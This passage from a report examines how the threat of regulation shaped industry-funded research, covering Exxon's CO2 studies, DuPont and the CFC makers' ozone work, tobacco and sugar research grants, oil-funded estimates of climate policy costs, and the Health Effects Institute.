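Shaw went on to call for "a very aggressive defensive program", because he saw a good chance that legislation affecting the business would pass. Environmental groups had already tried to hold back synthetic fuels by arguing that they would speed up the build-up of CO2. Shaw wanted Exxon to influence possible laws on environmental controls and to have reliable data ready when those groups intervened. He wanted laws to rest on "hard scientific data" and did not propose looking for favourable results. He also thought Exxon should be ahead of the government in telling the public about pollution, and he expected some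 ordinary commercial benefits, such as better forecasts of fuel demand.

He suggested first forming a small task force of a chemist, an environmental engineer and an oceanographer or climatologist, then hiring a scientist with a national reputation. His candidate was the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who was due to visit Exxon on 20 November.

The memo is about as clear a statement of defensive research as any company has written. But it can't account for the start of the CO2 programme, which Exxon had approved the year before. The memo's writer was also requesting money that they would have helped to spend. The request largely failed for CO2; fourteen months later, Long recommended against a larger programme.

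Other papers support the regulatory motive. The Senate Budget Committee quotes a 1980 communications plan in which Exxon said the research mattered to it because future public decisions on CO2 could limit the burning of fossil fuels. PBS's *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* quotes a March 1978 memo that suggests other motives too. In it, Weinberg hoped to put Exxon's technology and leadership into a project "aimed at benefitting mankind". He was writing to colleagues, not to the public, which is some reason to believe him.

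A former employee gave a different explanation in an email that the Union of Concerned Scientists published, saying that Exxon first became interested in climate change in 1981 because it wanted to develop the Natuna gas field off Indonesia, which was rich in CO2. That is too late to explain the tanker project, but Natuna may have sustained some of Exxon's interest in CO2 after the project ended.

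### How accurate the projections were

Around 1980 Exxon began hiring climate modellers from universities, including Brian Flannery. Modelling had appealed to Long because predicted temperatures would determine how seriously Congress, federal research agencies and the public took the problem, but Long had thought the necessary skills were too scarce.

In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who directed theoretical research, reported the modellers' results to Exxon headquarters. The modellers had tested a proposal by Reginald Newell, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that extra heat at the equator mostly evaporates water instead of raising the temperature, so CO2 might cause much less warming than other scientists predicted. An oil company would have welcomed that conclusion. Exxon's simple model confirmed the effect near the equator, but extra warming at the poles made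 up for it, and the global average stayed within the range most scientists accepted, 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of CO2. Cohen attached a plan to present and publish the work, subject to the company's clearance.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how the company's projections had turned out. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside work.

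They compared each projection with the temperatures later observed, up to 2019 in most cases. The simplest comparison is between rates of warming per decade. But a good model can miss the right rate if its user guesses wrongly how much CO2 people will emit, so the second comparison corrects for that. It uses radiative forcing, the extra energy that added CO2 traps, in watts per square metre:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(later CO2 concentration ÷ earlier CO2 concentration)

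A doubling of CO2 gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts, of forcing. Dividing a model's projected warming by its projected forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming it implies for a doubling. For example, if a model projects 0.6°C of warming while CO2 rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, the forcing is 1.0 watt and the implied warming for a doubling is about 2.2°C. Supran and colleagues made the same calculation for the real climate and checked whether the result differed from the model's by more than the uncertainty in both.

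Ten of the 16 projections agreed with what happened on the first comparison, and 12 did on the second. Some projections are high and low versions of the same graph. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 agreed on the first comparison and 9 of 12 on the second. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these two ways of counting. On average, the company's scientists had projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, which was the same as academic and government models of the period, within the uncertainty.

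A projection with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, and two of the three datasets without error bars failed the first comparison. The skill score, a stricter measure, is 100 percent for a perfect projection and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. The company's worst projection was its earliest, from 1977, which predicted too much warming.

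Two of the researchers, Supran and Oreskes, disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But they followed an established method, and the graphs they checked are public. Exxon's modellers did as well as people who had no stake in the answer, which makes it hard to argue that a defensive purpose spoiled the science. The company said something different in public. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science did not yet allow "reasonable predictions" about the climate.

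### The rest of the oil industry

Any law on CO2 would have affected every oil company, yet in 1981 Long found that the other companies did little more than attend government meetings on the subject. The industry's trade body, the American Petroleum Institute (API), had a small CO2 study group that included Exxon, but the group had no formal research proposal. Exxon may have contributed to the slow start. According to Climate Files' *1979 Exxon Memo about API's CO2 Effects Paper*, when API was considering taking up CO2 as an emerging issue, Exxon advised that it was not a high priority and pointed to its own tanker study.

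API did pay for some research later. Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, reported in June 1983 that it was taking part in API projects to improve climate models. Mobil also expected that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the greenhouse effect became an urgent national concern, and it responded by following other people's research.

The threat of regulation alone can't explain why Exxon spent so much more than companies that faced the same threat. One possible reason comes from Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, in which a single firm often does most of the work and its rival benefits. Exxon may also have spent more because Shaw and Black had raised the issue with its management and because it had plenty of money in 1978.

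### Why Exxon cut the programme

Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* traces the cuts to the scoping study of January 1981, and quotes its statement that there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". The study does not list this among its reasons for limiting research. Long recommended that Exxon continue its existing projects and not draw up a larger plan. The stated reasons were that the existing work met Exxon's needs, that more would require scarce skills, and that the government was unlikely to help pay. The sentence about legislation is in a separate section on the political situation. The legislative outlook may still have influenced the recommendation, since the study discussed it.

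That May, Exxon prepared a public position. According to Climate Files' summary, the position was that CO2 would take about a hundred years to double, which left enough time to study the problem before any restrictions on fossil fuel became necessary. A company that holds this view has a reason to support research but little reason to hurry it.

On 18 June 1982, A. M. Natkin of Exxon's corporate science department told Weinberg that the CO2 budget would fall immediately from $900,000 to $385,000, and to $150,000 the following year. On 14 July, Cohen cancelled the work on the Esso Atlantic, according to Climate Files' *1982 Letter Cutting Back Exxon CO2 Greenhouse Project*. The team had not finished processing its data and had published one paper, about the equipment. Columbia's scientists later used the measurements in their own papers. The wine project also lapsed. Long reported that it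 had begun in 1980, but Garvey remembered that Exxon had decided against it.

ExxonMobil denies that it turned away from the science. Its spokesman Ken Cohen questioned whether the company had "curtailed" the research at all, and the company says it has done climate research continuously since the 1970s, including work it funded at MIT. Another spokesman declined to give Inside Climate News any further budget figures for the 1980s. The company has posted Shaw and McCall's 1980 forecast, *CO2 Greenhouse Effect*, on one of its own websites. Justin Anderson, a lawyer for the company, also attached a copy to a motion to dismiss a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts (*Affidavit of Justin Anderson*).

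ExxonMobil is right that the work did not stop. The modelling continued and led to three peer-reviewed studies in the mid-1980s, all in line with mainstream science. But "curtailed" seems a fair word for a budget that fell by 83 percent in about a year and was still no more than $250,000 a year in 1985 and 1986.

Garvey attributed the end of the tanker project to the collapse of the oil market about two years after the modelling began. Exxon laid off staff across the corporation and stopped the project abruptly. This explanation fits the date of the cut well but doesn't account for its size. The cut saved $750,000 a year, about an eighth of one percent of a research and development budget that exceeded $600 million in 1981. If all of Exxon's research had shrunk by the same 83 percent, about $100 million would have been left, and Garvey describes nothing so drastic. Managers needed to save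 money, but they chose to cut this research by an unusually large proportion.

Several things made the CO2 work easy to give up. The tanker project was expensive compared with modelling, which needs a few scientists and a computer. Exxon's 1978 plan had counted on federal money that never came. No law was near, either. Natkin wrote that $150,000 a year would be enough to keep an expert who could follow new discoveries and "respond to various inquiries". A company that expected a bill in the next Congress would probably have wanted more than that. But Natkin does not mention legislation in the passages that Inside Climate News quotes, so the weaker threat of regulation is a plausible but undocumented cause.

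The threat of regulation returned at the end of the 1980s, when climate change became a matter of political debate, but Exxon's scientists published no peer-reviewed climate studies from 1986 to 1990. From 1988 the company put much more effort into stressing how uncertain the science was, and the industry paid for studies of what climate policy would cost. Papers appear years after the work behind them, so the gap partly reflects the cuts of 1982. Even so, the record does not fit a simple rule that more threat produces more research on the hazard. In 1978 Exxon could hope that better measurements would show a smaller problem, but by 1988 it had little reason to expect that, given the results from its own models.

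### The CFC makers' ozone research

CFCs allow a better test of timing than CO2, because the threat of regulation rose, fell and rose again within about fifteen years. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

The chemical industry had started to look at the problem early, although Shaw had thought it was caught unprepared. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) quotes an invitation that DuPont sent to other CFC makers in 1972. DuPont wrote that nearly a billion pounds of these gases escaped into the air each year, and that it was "prudent that we investigate any effects" on plants or animals. Nineteen companies formed a joint panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government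 laboratories.

The panel dates from 1972, two years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Nobody was yet proposing to restrict CFCs on that ground, so a specific rule can't have prompted the panel. The makers may have been cautious more generally, as the dispute over supersonic aircraft had just shown how quickly a question about the atmosphere could affect a business.

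After 1974 the research had an obvious defensive use. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into academic studies to confirm or dismiss the theory. During the studies, DuPont tried to persuade Congress and the agencies that they could safely wait two or three years. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the later effort to replace CFCs, say the industry also worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding of ozone research that might find fault with its product.

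The companies seem to have expected the research to clear CFCs. According to the American Institute of Physics, Kevin Fay, who led the industry's lobbying alliance, later told Congress that in 1980 its members had believed rigorous analysis would eventually disprove the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. They changed their minds after industry scientists took part in an international assessment in 1986. Like the chromium makers, the companies had funded research that produced evidence against them, but they had funded outside scientists, who could publish it.

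### DuPont's search for substitutes

Research on substitutes followed the threat of regulation more closely. DuPont has said it began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. The table shows DuPont's later decisions alongside the pressure for regulation.

| Period | Pressure for rules | DuPont's work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s to 1980 | US ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978; EPA proposal in 1980 to cover other uses | Research programme; findings published in 1980 |
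| Early 1980s | Reagan administration unsympathetic to wider rules | Funding withdrawn |
| 1986–87 | Calls for deep cuts after the discovery of the ozone hole; Montreal Protocol signed in September 1987 | Renewed move towards substitutes |
| 1988–89 | Evidence of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere; faster phase-out expected | Phase-out of CFCs announced; work on substitutes speeded up |

The pattern is what one would expect if the threat of regulation drove the research, and the pause in the early 1980s is the most useful evidence for testing that explanation. *Du Pont*, a critique by the campaign group Greenpeace, claims that the company suspended the research once Ronald Reagan took office because it knew that political pressure would ease. Maxwell and Briscoe mention the political change too, but add a scientific reason. In reports from 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences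 put the likely loss of ozone at 2 to 4 percent, far below the 16 percent in the report that preceded the EPA's proposal. Those reports came too late to be the cause if DuPont stopped in 1981, but they may have mattered as much as the election if it stopped in 1983. Neither account gives an exact date or a yearly budget, so the reason for the pause remains unclear.

DuPont instead concluded that the market, not corporate policy, had ended its programme to find CFC replacements. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, called these "the market realities".

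This explanation overlaps with the regulatory one. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Nobody would buy them unless a government restricted the cheaper product, so the size of the market depended on regulation. When regulation became unlikely, the substitutes lost their expected customers. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have behaved just as DuPont did, even without fear of liability or concern about the ozone layer.

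Atmospheric research, which did not depend on customers in this way, seems to have continued through the lull. DuPont hired an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, in the early 1980s, and the companies' joint panel was still active when scientists turned to the Antarctic. British researchers reported the ozone hole there in 1985. In June 1986 McFarland and a colleague, Joe Steed, began to calculate how rising CFC production would affect ozone, and found significant loss under almost every assumption they tested. By September DuPont had publicly accepted international limits on production. It could respond that quickly partly because it had kept people who understood the subject.

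DuPont has always maintained that science decided the matter. *Du Pont's position on CFCs* reports manager Joseph Glas's view that the company's position evolved with the best available scientific information. Another official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when DuPont decided to end CFC production. That decision came within days of a report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue, from interviews with DuPont officials, that management had settled the company's direction in 1986. Its main CFCs were barely profitable then, substitutes promised better margins, and Steed believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

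The ozone hole made the science more alarming and regulation more likely at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of the two using DuPont's record alone. A comparison with Europe helps a little, because European makers could read the same studies but faced less pressure at home, where governments had rejected an aerosol ban. They kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and in 1987 they accepted limits only at levels that still allowed some growth. When DuPont came out in favour of limits, the European makers suspected that it had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. Their suspicion was premature, since in 1988 company officials still put replacements for the main uses at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

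Once a phase-out was certain, companies developed replacements quickly. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* reports that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on one family of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), by the end of 1989. Competing companies also worked together to test the safety of the new chemicals. One joint programme studied their toxicity and another studied what happened to them in the atmosphere. This avoided duplication, and Andersen and colleagues add that results from respected outside scientists persuaded regulators sooner. The companies now needed evidence of safety to sell the replacements, which gave them a much stronger reason to look for hazards than they ever had with CFCs.

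DuPont also argued that even the possibility of a rule would discourage companies from investing enough in research on substitutes. It was responding to environmental groups that had proposed banning many hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as well as CFCs. HCFCs damage ozone much less than CFCs, and DuPont planned to use them to meet up to 40 percent of future demand. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by the next year DuPont had accepted rules on the most harmful of them.

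## Tobacco, sugar and research into other causes

Exxon and the CFC makers mostly paid for research on what their own products did. Tobacco and sugar companies also paid outside scientists to study something else, such as other pollutants in indoor air or a vaccine against tooth decay. Many of these studies were competent, but a company can change what officials believe just by choosing which questions scientists study.

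### How sound studies can mislead

As a made-up example, suppose that a company's product and damp housing each raise the risk of a lung disease by 20 percent. A single study measures such an increase with a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of 20 percentage points. Averaging several equally good studies makes the error smaller:

standard error of the average = 20 ÷ √(number of studies)

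Scientists usually accept an effect once the estimate is about twice its standard error. Public funders pay for two studies of each cause, which reduces the error to about 14 points, still too large to establish either cause. The company then pays for 14 more studies of damp. With 16 studies, the error for damp falls to 5 points, so its effect is four times its error, while the effect of the product is still only 1.4 times its error. An official who reads all 18 studies will probably conclude that damp causes the disease and that the evidence on the product is unclear, even though the two are equally dangerous and none of the studies contains a mistake.

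The company took little risk, because it would have lost little more than the cost of the grants if damp had turned out to be harmless.

The extra studies do not weaken the evidence about the product, and their findings about damp are useful. They may also improve later studies of the product, because people who use it may also live in damper homes and researchers have to separate the two effects. But the extra studies mislead people when they compare causes, or when the grants draw scientists away from studying the product.

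In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero finds no consistent link between industry sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods, although sponsored studies more often reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Checking the methods of sponsored studies therefore won't reveal the problem. Bero's other explanations for the difference in conclusions are how researchers frame the question, how they carry out the work, and whether anyone publishes it.

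### Tobacco's outside grants

In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. According to Bero, internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, show that the companies wanted the council to convince the public that the danger was unproven. Respected scientists sat on the council's advisory board, but they did not review every grant. From 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Law firms also paid for research directly, including studies of stress, low-protein diets and genetic factors in lung disease.

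Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a 1978 memo to the company's chairman that the council had begun as public relations. Its research had since also met a legal responsibility, and the special projects had helped the industry find scientists to testify in lawsuits and before legislatures. People in the industry had also suggested that research should help it respond quickly to anti-smoking groups. The threat of regulation and lawsuits therefore explains the later grants better than it explains the council's creation, when the companies may have worried more about losing customers.

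Smoking bans became a serious prospect in the 1980s. A Japanese study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer in 1981, and in 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it caused disease. Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard responded in 1988 by founding the Center for Indoor Air Research. Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes their aim of broadening research beyond the "misplaced emphasis" on tobacco smoke to indoor air in general.

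*Industry-Funded Research and Conflict-of-Interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the center's two types of grant. Outside scientists reviewed one type, and tobacco executives awarded the other directly. The table gives the paper's counts, as Bero later reported them.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved them | A board of scientists | Tobacco company executives |
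| Awards, 1989–93 | $11.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Main subject | Other indoor pollutants (70 percent of projects) | Second-hand smoke (almost two thirds of projects) |

The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position. Most of them measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not how it affected their health, which suited the industry's argument that exposures were too low to matter. Barnes and Bero suggest that the companies wanted this work for hearings and lawsuits, and that the peer-reviewed grants may have served to win credibility and draw attention away from smoke. In this report's terms, the executives' projects were defensive research and many of the peer-reviewed ones were diversionary.

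The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence of diversion than it may seem, because indoor air contains many pollutants and a neutral institute would also spend much of its money on things other than tobacco smoke. To interpret it, we would need to know what public funders of indoor air research were choosing at the time. The change in the center's mission is stronger evidence. In 1992, the year the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen, it removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and its research then moved away from the health effects of smoke. As with Exxon after 1988, a growing threat of regulation did not lead to more research on the hazard.

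The companies used the results in debates over regulation. Data from two of the executives' projects went to OSHA's hearings on indoor air, and data from a third went to a congressional hearing on banning smoking in aircraft. Six scientists funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all their statements supported the industry. One study the center funded concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in the study.

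The 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to second-hand smoke, is the most direct evidence that a threatened rule prompted research. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Barnes, Glantz and Hammond, 2007) reports that the study grew out of an industry plan to block any OSHA standard on second-hand smoke, and that R. J. Reynolds originated the study and kept substantial control of it. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which helped the industry argue that people breathed little smoke at work compared with at home. Barnes and colleagues calculate from the same data that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers.

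Damp housing, as in the earlier example, was also part of a real case. In the 1990s Philip Morris prepared talking points attributing children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. In the same period, the center planned grants on asthma and allergy, explaining in a 1997 draft that asthma could be fatal and was increasing, especially in inner cities. Those are good reasons for anyone to study asthma, so a list of grants alone can't show what a funder wanted.

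The center closed in 1998 as part of the tobacco companies' legal settlement with American states. Philip Morris began a similar programme in 2000, and three of its six scientific advisers had worked with the old center. Because the settlement forced the center to close, the closure doesn't show whether the companies would have stopped funding it once the threat of smoking bans had passed.

Most officials read reviews instead of single studies, so bias in reviews may matter more than bias in the choice of topics. Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of second-hand smoke. The only factor that predicted whether a review found second-hand smoke harmless was whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. The quality of the review made no difference. Bero reports that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times as likely to have tobacco funding as the others. The reviewers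 were answering the same question from much the same evidence, so the choice of topic can't explain why their conclusions differed.

### The sugar trade and tooth decay

When the tobacco companies started their research body in 1954, they hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation. The foundation, a trade body, had funded science since 1943. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, studied its dental programme through the papers of a chemist who had advised it. In its annual report for 1950, the foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar was involved in tooth decay and said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

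In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to end tooth decay within ten years. The next year the foundation joined chocolate and confectionery companies in funding Bertram Cohen at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, who used monkeys to develop a vaccine against decay and enzymes to break up dental plaque. The project cost $120,000 a year, and the foundation contributed $12,000 between 1967 and 1970. The prospects were doubtful. An earlier vaccine had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 government scientists were suggesting that other measures would be necessary. A dental professor whom the foundation invited to speak in 1969 was sceptical about both the vaccine and the enzymes.

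The foundation also contributed to the government's planning. In October 1969 it held an expert panel that included eight of the nine members of the government's steering committee. The member not on the panel, Robert Fitzgerald, had done the research that identified sucrose, or table sugar, as the worst cause of one common type of cavity. The panel recommended studying which foods cause decay, but the foundation left this out of its summary of the main approaches. It then sent the government its own report.

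Kearns and colleagues compared that report line by line with the government's first call for research proposals, published in 1971, and found that 78 percent of the foundation's text had gone into the call. Of the 274 lines in the call that described research priorities, 110 were copies or close paraphrases. The call did not include a standard test to rank foods by how much decay they cause, although scientists at a government workshop had agreed in 1970 that they needed one.

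The copied text shows how much access the foundation had, but the government might have chosen the same priorities without that access. In September 1969, before the foundation sent its report, the dental institute's scientific director had already told a sugar industry meeting that eliminating sucrose was not a practical public health measure. Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute took that view. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further, saying the industry essentially ghost-wrote much of the policy. That may fairly describe the wording, but it doesn't show who chose the priorities.

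Fluoride treatments and sealants, two areas of research that the foundation favoured, were the programme's main successes. The foundation also favoured enzyme mouth rinses, but by 1976 these had failed to reproduce in people the results they had achieved in animals. A 1980 survey found over 30 percent less tooth decay in children than a survey from the early 1970s, though 64 percent of children still had some decay.

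The missing test later affected regulation. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting children's advertising for foods that cause tooth decay, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered warning labels. Lobbying was a major reason these proposals failed, but Kearns and colleagues report that people also blamed the lack of a standard test. Scientists agreed on a test in 1985, with industry input, but only for supporting claims that a food was safe for teeth.

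These proposals came about a decade after the foundation chose its topics, so they can't have caused the choice. An internal report gives a commercial reason, describing tooth decay as one of the main obstacles to people's acceptance of sucrose. A company worried only about sales would have had the same reason to prefer a vaccine to a diet with less sugar.

### The rat study

In 1968 the foundation began paying W. F. R. Pover at the University of Birmingham to study how gut bacteria affect the way rats process sugar and starch. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed what happened to the project in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. The project's first notable result was the accidental finding that the urine of rats on a high-sugar diet contained less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase. Other scientists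 had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer.

The main experiment used rats raised without gut bacteria. In August 1970 Pover reported that their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell sharply when they ate a lot of sugar. He next planned to give the same rats bacteria and test whether sugar then raised their triglycerides. A rise would have shown that bacteria turn sugar into blood fat, at least in rats, and would have supported scientists who thought sugar was worse for the heart than starch. Pover needed about 12 more weeks of funding. In September the foundation's research director rated the project's value as "nil", and the foundation stopped funding it after 27 months and $29,304. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

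They argue that publication could have prompted regulators to intervene. A 1958 law required the FDA to stop treating a food ingredient as generally safe if it caused cancer in animals. The sugar industry had a recent example of the agency acting on evidence from rats. In October 1969, the FDA had removed cyclamates, the artificial sweeteners that had taken customers from sugar, from its list of safe ingredients because of bladder tumours in rats.

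There is little evidence, though, that this fear ended the study. The foundation had reported the enzyme result by September 1969, and it went on paying Pover for another year, most of it after the FDA had acted on cyclamates. A change in an enzyme is also much weaker evidence of cancer risk than a tumour. Kearns and colleagues quote no document in which anyone at the foundation mentions the FDA as a reason for stopping. The triglyceride result is a more likely cause because it came just before the decision, but it most directly threatened sugar's reputation. The foundation was also conducting a wider review of its projects at the time, and may have dropped the study for ordinary reasons.

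Historians disagree about the sugar papers more generally. The foundation had secretly paid Harvard scientists for a review, published in 1967, that played down the evidence linking sugar to heart disease. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) reports that David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer looked at the archives and found no "smoking gun" showing that the industry had derailed dietary policy. They object mostly to claims about the effect of the money. A company can try to steer research and still make little difference, especially if many independent scientists already hold the view it prefers.

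### What climate policy would cost

Oil companies also funded research that could not reflect badly on their product. After climate change became a political issue in 1988, they paid economists to estimate what it would cost to limit emissions. The historian Benjamin Franta has traced this work, much of it done by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, from the 1990s to the 2010s. According to Franta, the consultants' models inflated the costs and ignored the benefits of preventing climate change, and the industry often presented the results to the public as independent. Opponents of climate policy used the results to argue against carbon pricing and American participation in climate agreements.

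An accurate estimate can also mislead if it covers only costs. If a policy costs 100 and prevents damage worth 150, a study of its cost will correctly report a loss of 100. Legislators need that number, which government economists also calculate, but they can't judge the policy without also knowing the value of the damage it prevents.

Regulation is easier to identify as the cause of these cost estimates than of the tobacco and sugar studies. Research on asthma or tooth decay has many possible uses, but an estimate of what a proposed carbon tax would cost has few outside the debate over that tax. The estimates also did not depend on doubt about climate science, so they remained useful to the industry as the evidence of warming grew.

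### Comparisons across industries

Case studies like these come from industries with unusually bad reputations. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for evidence from any field and found 36 studies of how sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, in a review summarised by the University of Sydney (2018). Nineteen compared topics by source of funding and showed that companies favour work on things they can sell. Seven used internal documents and described companies steering whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers described their experience. Industry money tended to move their work towards commercial uses. The researchers disagreed about whether companies should help set research agendas, and those who accepted industry money tended to be more favourable to this.

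The earlier food industry figures, 40 percent of publications on physical activity and about 10 percent on highly processed food, come from a count that started with the websites of ten large companies. Only Coca-Cola and Mars described their research in enough detail to be included. Their 37 projects led to 204 publications, nearly nine in ten of them from Coca-Cola's grants. Only 47 of the 204 were about a product the sponsor sold. Of those, 33 had a favourable conclusion and two an unfavourable one.

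Mars and Coca-Cola chose very different topics. Of the 24 publications from Mars's projects, 23 were about nutrients, such as the flavanols in cocoa, and one was about exercise. Both companies sell sugary products and had reason to fear rules on sugar, so that fear alone can't explain the difference. Mars could hope to show that an ingredient of chocolate was healthy, whereas Coca-Cola had less to gain from studying the contents of its drinks.

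Direct comparisons of company-funded research with other research have found less evidence that funders influence which topics are studied. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero sorted 121 long-term studies of nutrition and obesity by topic and funder. The differences between company-funded studies and the rest were not statistically significant, and a similar analysis of clinical trials found the same. Some company funding may have gone undisclosed, which would hide a real difference.

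Company money also supports only a limited share of research. Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows* reports that about 13 percent of studies in ten leading nutrition journals had links to the food industry. If 40 percent of those studies were about exercise, compared with 10 percent of the rest, exercise would make up about 14 percent of all the studies instead of 10. That shift would hardly change a large field, but the same money could dominate a small one, such as indoor air research in 1990.

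Other researchers have concluded that commercial money has not significantly skewed university research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* objects that their surveys and case studies look only for direct ties, while a university with company partners may pass those companies' priorities on to other universities. It analysed 95,415 articles in leading medical and biological journals and found that large drug companies were among the organisations that published most, and that the articles focused more on drug treatments than on social and environmental causes of disease. But public funders and scientists may favour molecular biology for their own reasons, so these findings can't show that companies caused the focus on drugs.

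None of these designs is good at isolating regulation as a cause. The US National Academies note that comparing funded and unfunded studies can detect bias but can't show how it arises. If the funded studies cover different topics, the company may have avoided questions that could hurt it, it may have wanted to sell something, or scientists who already believed in exercise may have applied for Coca-Cola's money. Internal documents can reveal motives, but they are available mainly for companies that have been sued. A stronger test would follow a company's grants year by year as a tax or ban became more or less likely, and compare them with the grants of a similar company that wasn't facing one.

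Existing rules can also determine who does the research, even without any threat of new ones. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018 but regulates it as a drug for research purposes. Scientists may not use cannabis products from ordinary shops in clinical trials, so they have to get cannabis from the companies that make it. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) found 72 articles about cannabis whose authors had ties to Canadian producers. Ten of them studied safety or harm, including effects on driving, and about 15 studied cannabis as a treatment. The companies were evidently willing to take part in some risk research, but the rule makes it hard for anyone to test their products without their involvement.

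### The Health Effects Institute

One proposed remedy is to make companies pay for research without letting them choose it. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (Fabbri, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2025) mentions doing this through special taxes on manufacturers or compulsory contributions. The Health Effects Institute has been a voluntary version for American air pollution research since 1980, with roughly equal funding from the EPA and the motor industry. Its founding chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. Carmakers had a regulatory reason to take part, because in 1977 Congress had barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health.

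The institute consults its sponsors about its plans, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee reviews each final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes both, whatever the result. The tobacco companies' indoor air center also had a board of scientists, but its executives could award grants without the board, and no government agency shared the cost.

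In the 1990s, two large studies found that people in American cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier, and in 1997 the EPA used them to justify strict new limits. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard held the data for one study and had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team that had not worked on the original research, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

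Krewski's team, whose work carmakers had helped pay for, reported in 2000 that the findings held up, which supported stricter rules. The first study had found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and the team calculated 28 percent. For the second study, the figure rose from 17 to 18 percent. The team also found that the risk was greater for people with less education and that sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths as well, which complicated the case for blaming particles alone.

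Other results were more welcome to industry. In 2002 scientists working on an institute-funded study of 90 American cities found that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the short-term effect of particles. Their estimate of the rise in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms fell from 0.41 to 0.27 percent, and the institute published the corrected analyses. In 2015 it reported that rats that breathed exhaust from new, cleaner diesel engines for up to 30 months did not develop lung cancer.

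In the institute's early years, some critics complained that it funded too much basic science to help officials who had to set limits. It later moved closer to the questions regulators faced. It still depends on its sponsors' willingness to pay, so its scientists choose their questions within a field that both carmakers and the EPA want studied. The check on the particle studies did not satisfy everyone who had asked for the data, and in 2013 the House of Representatives' science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the same records.

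## Chemicals and the duty to test or report

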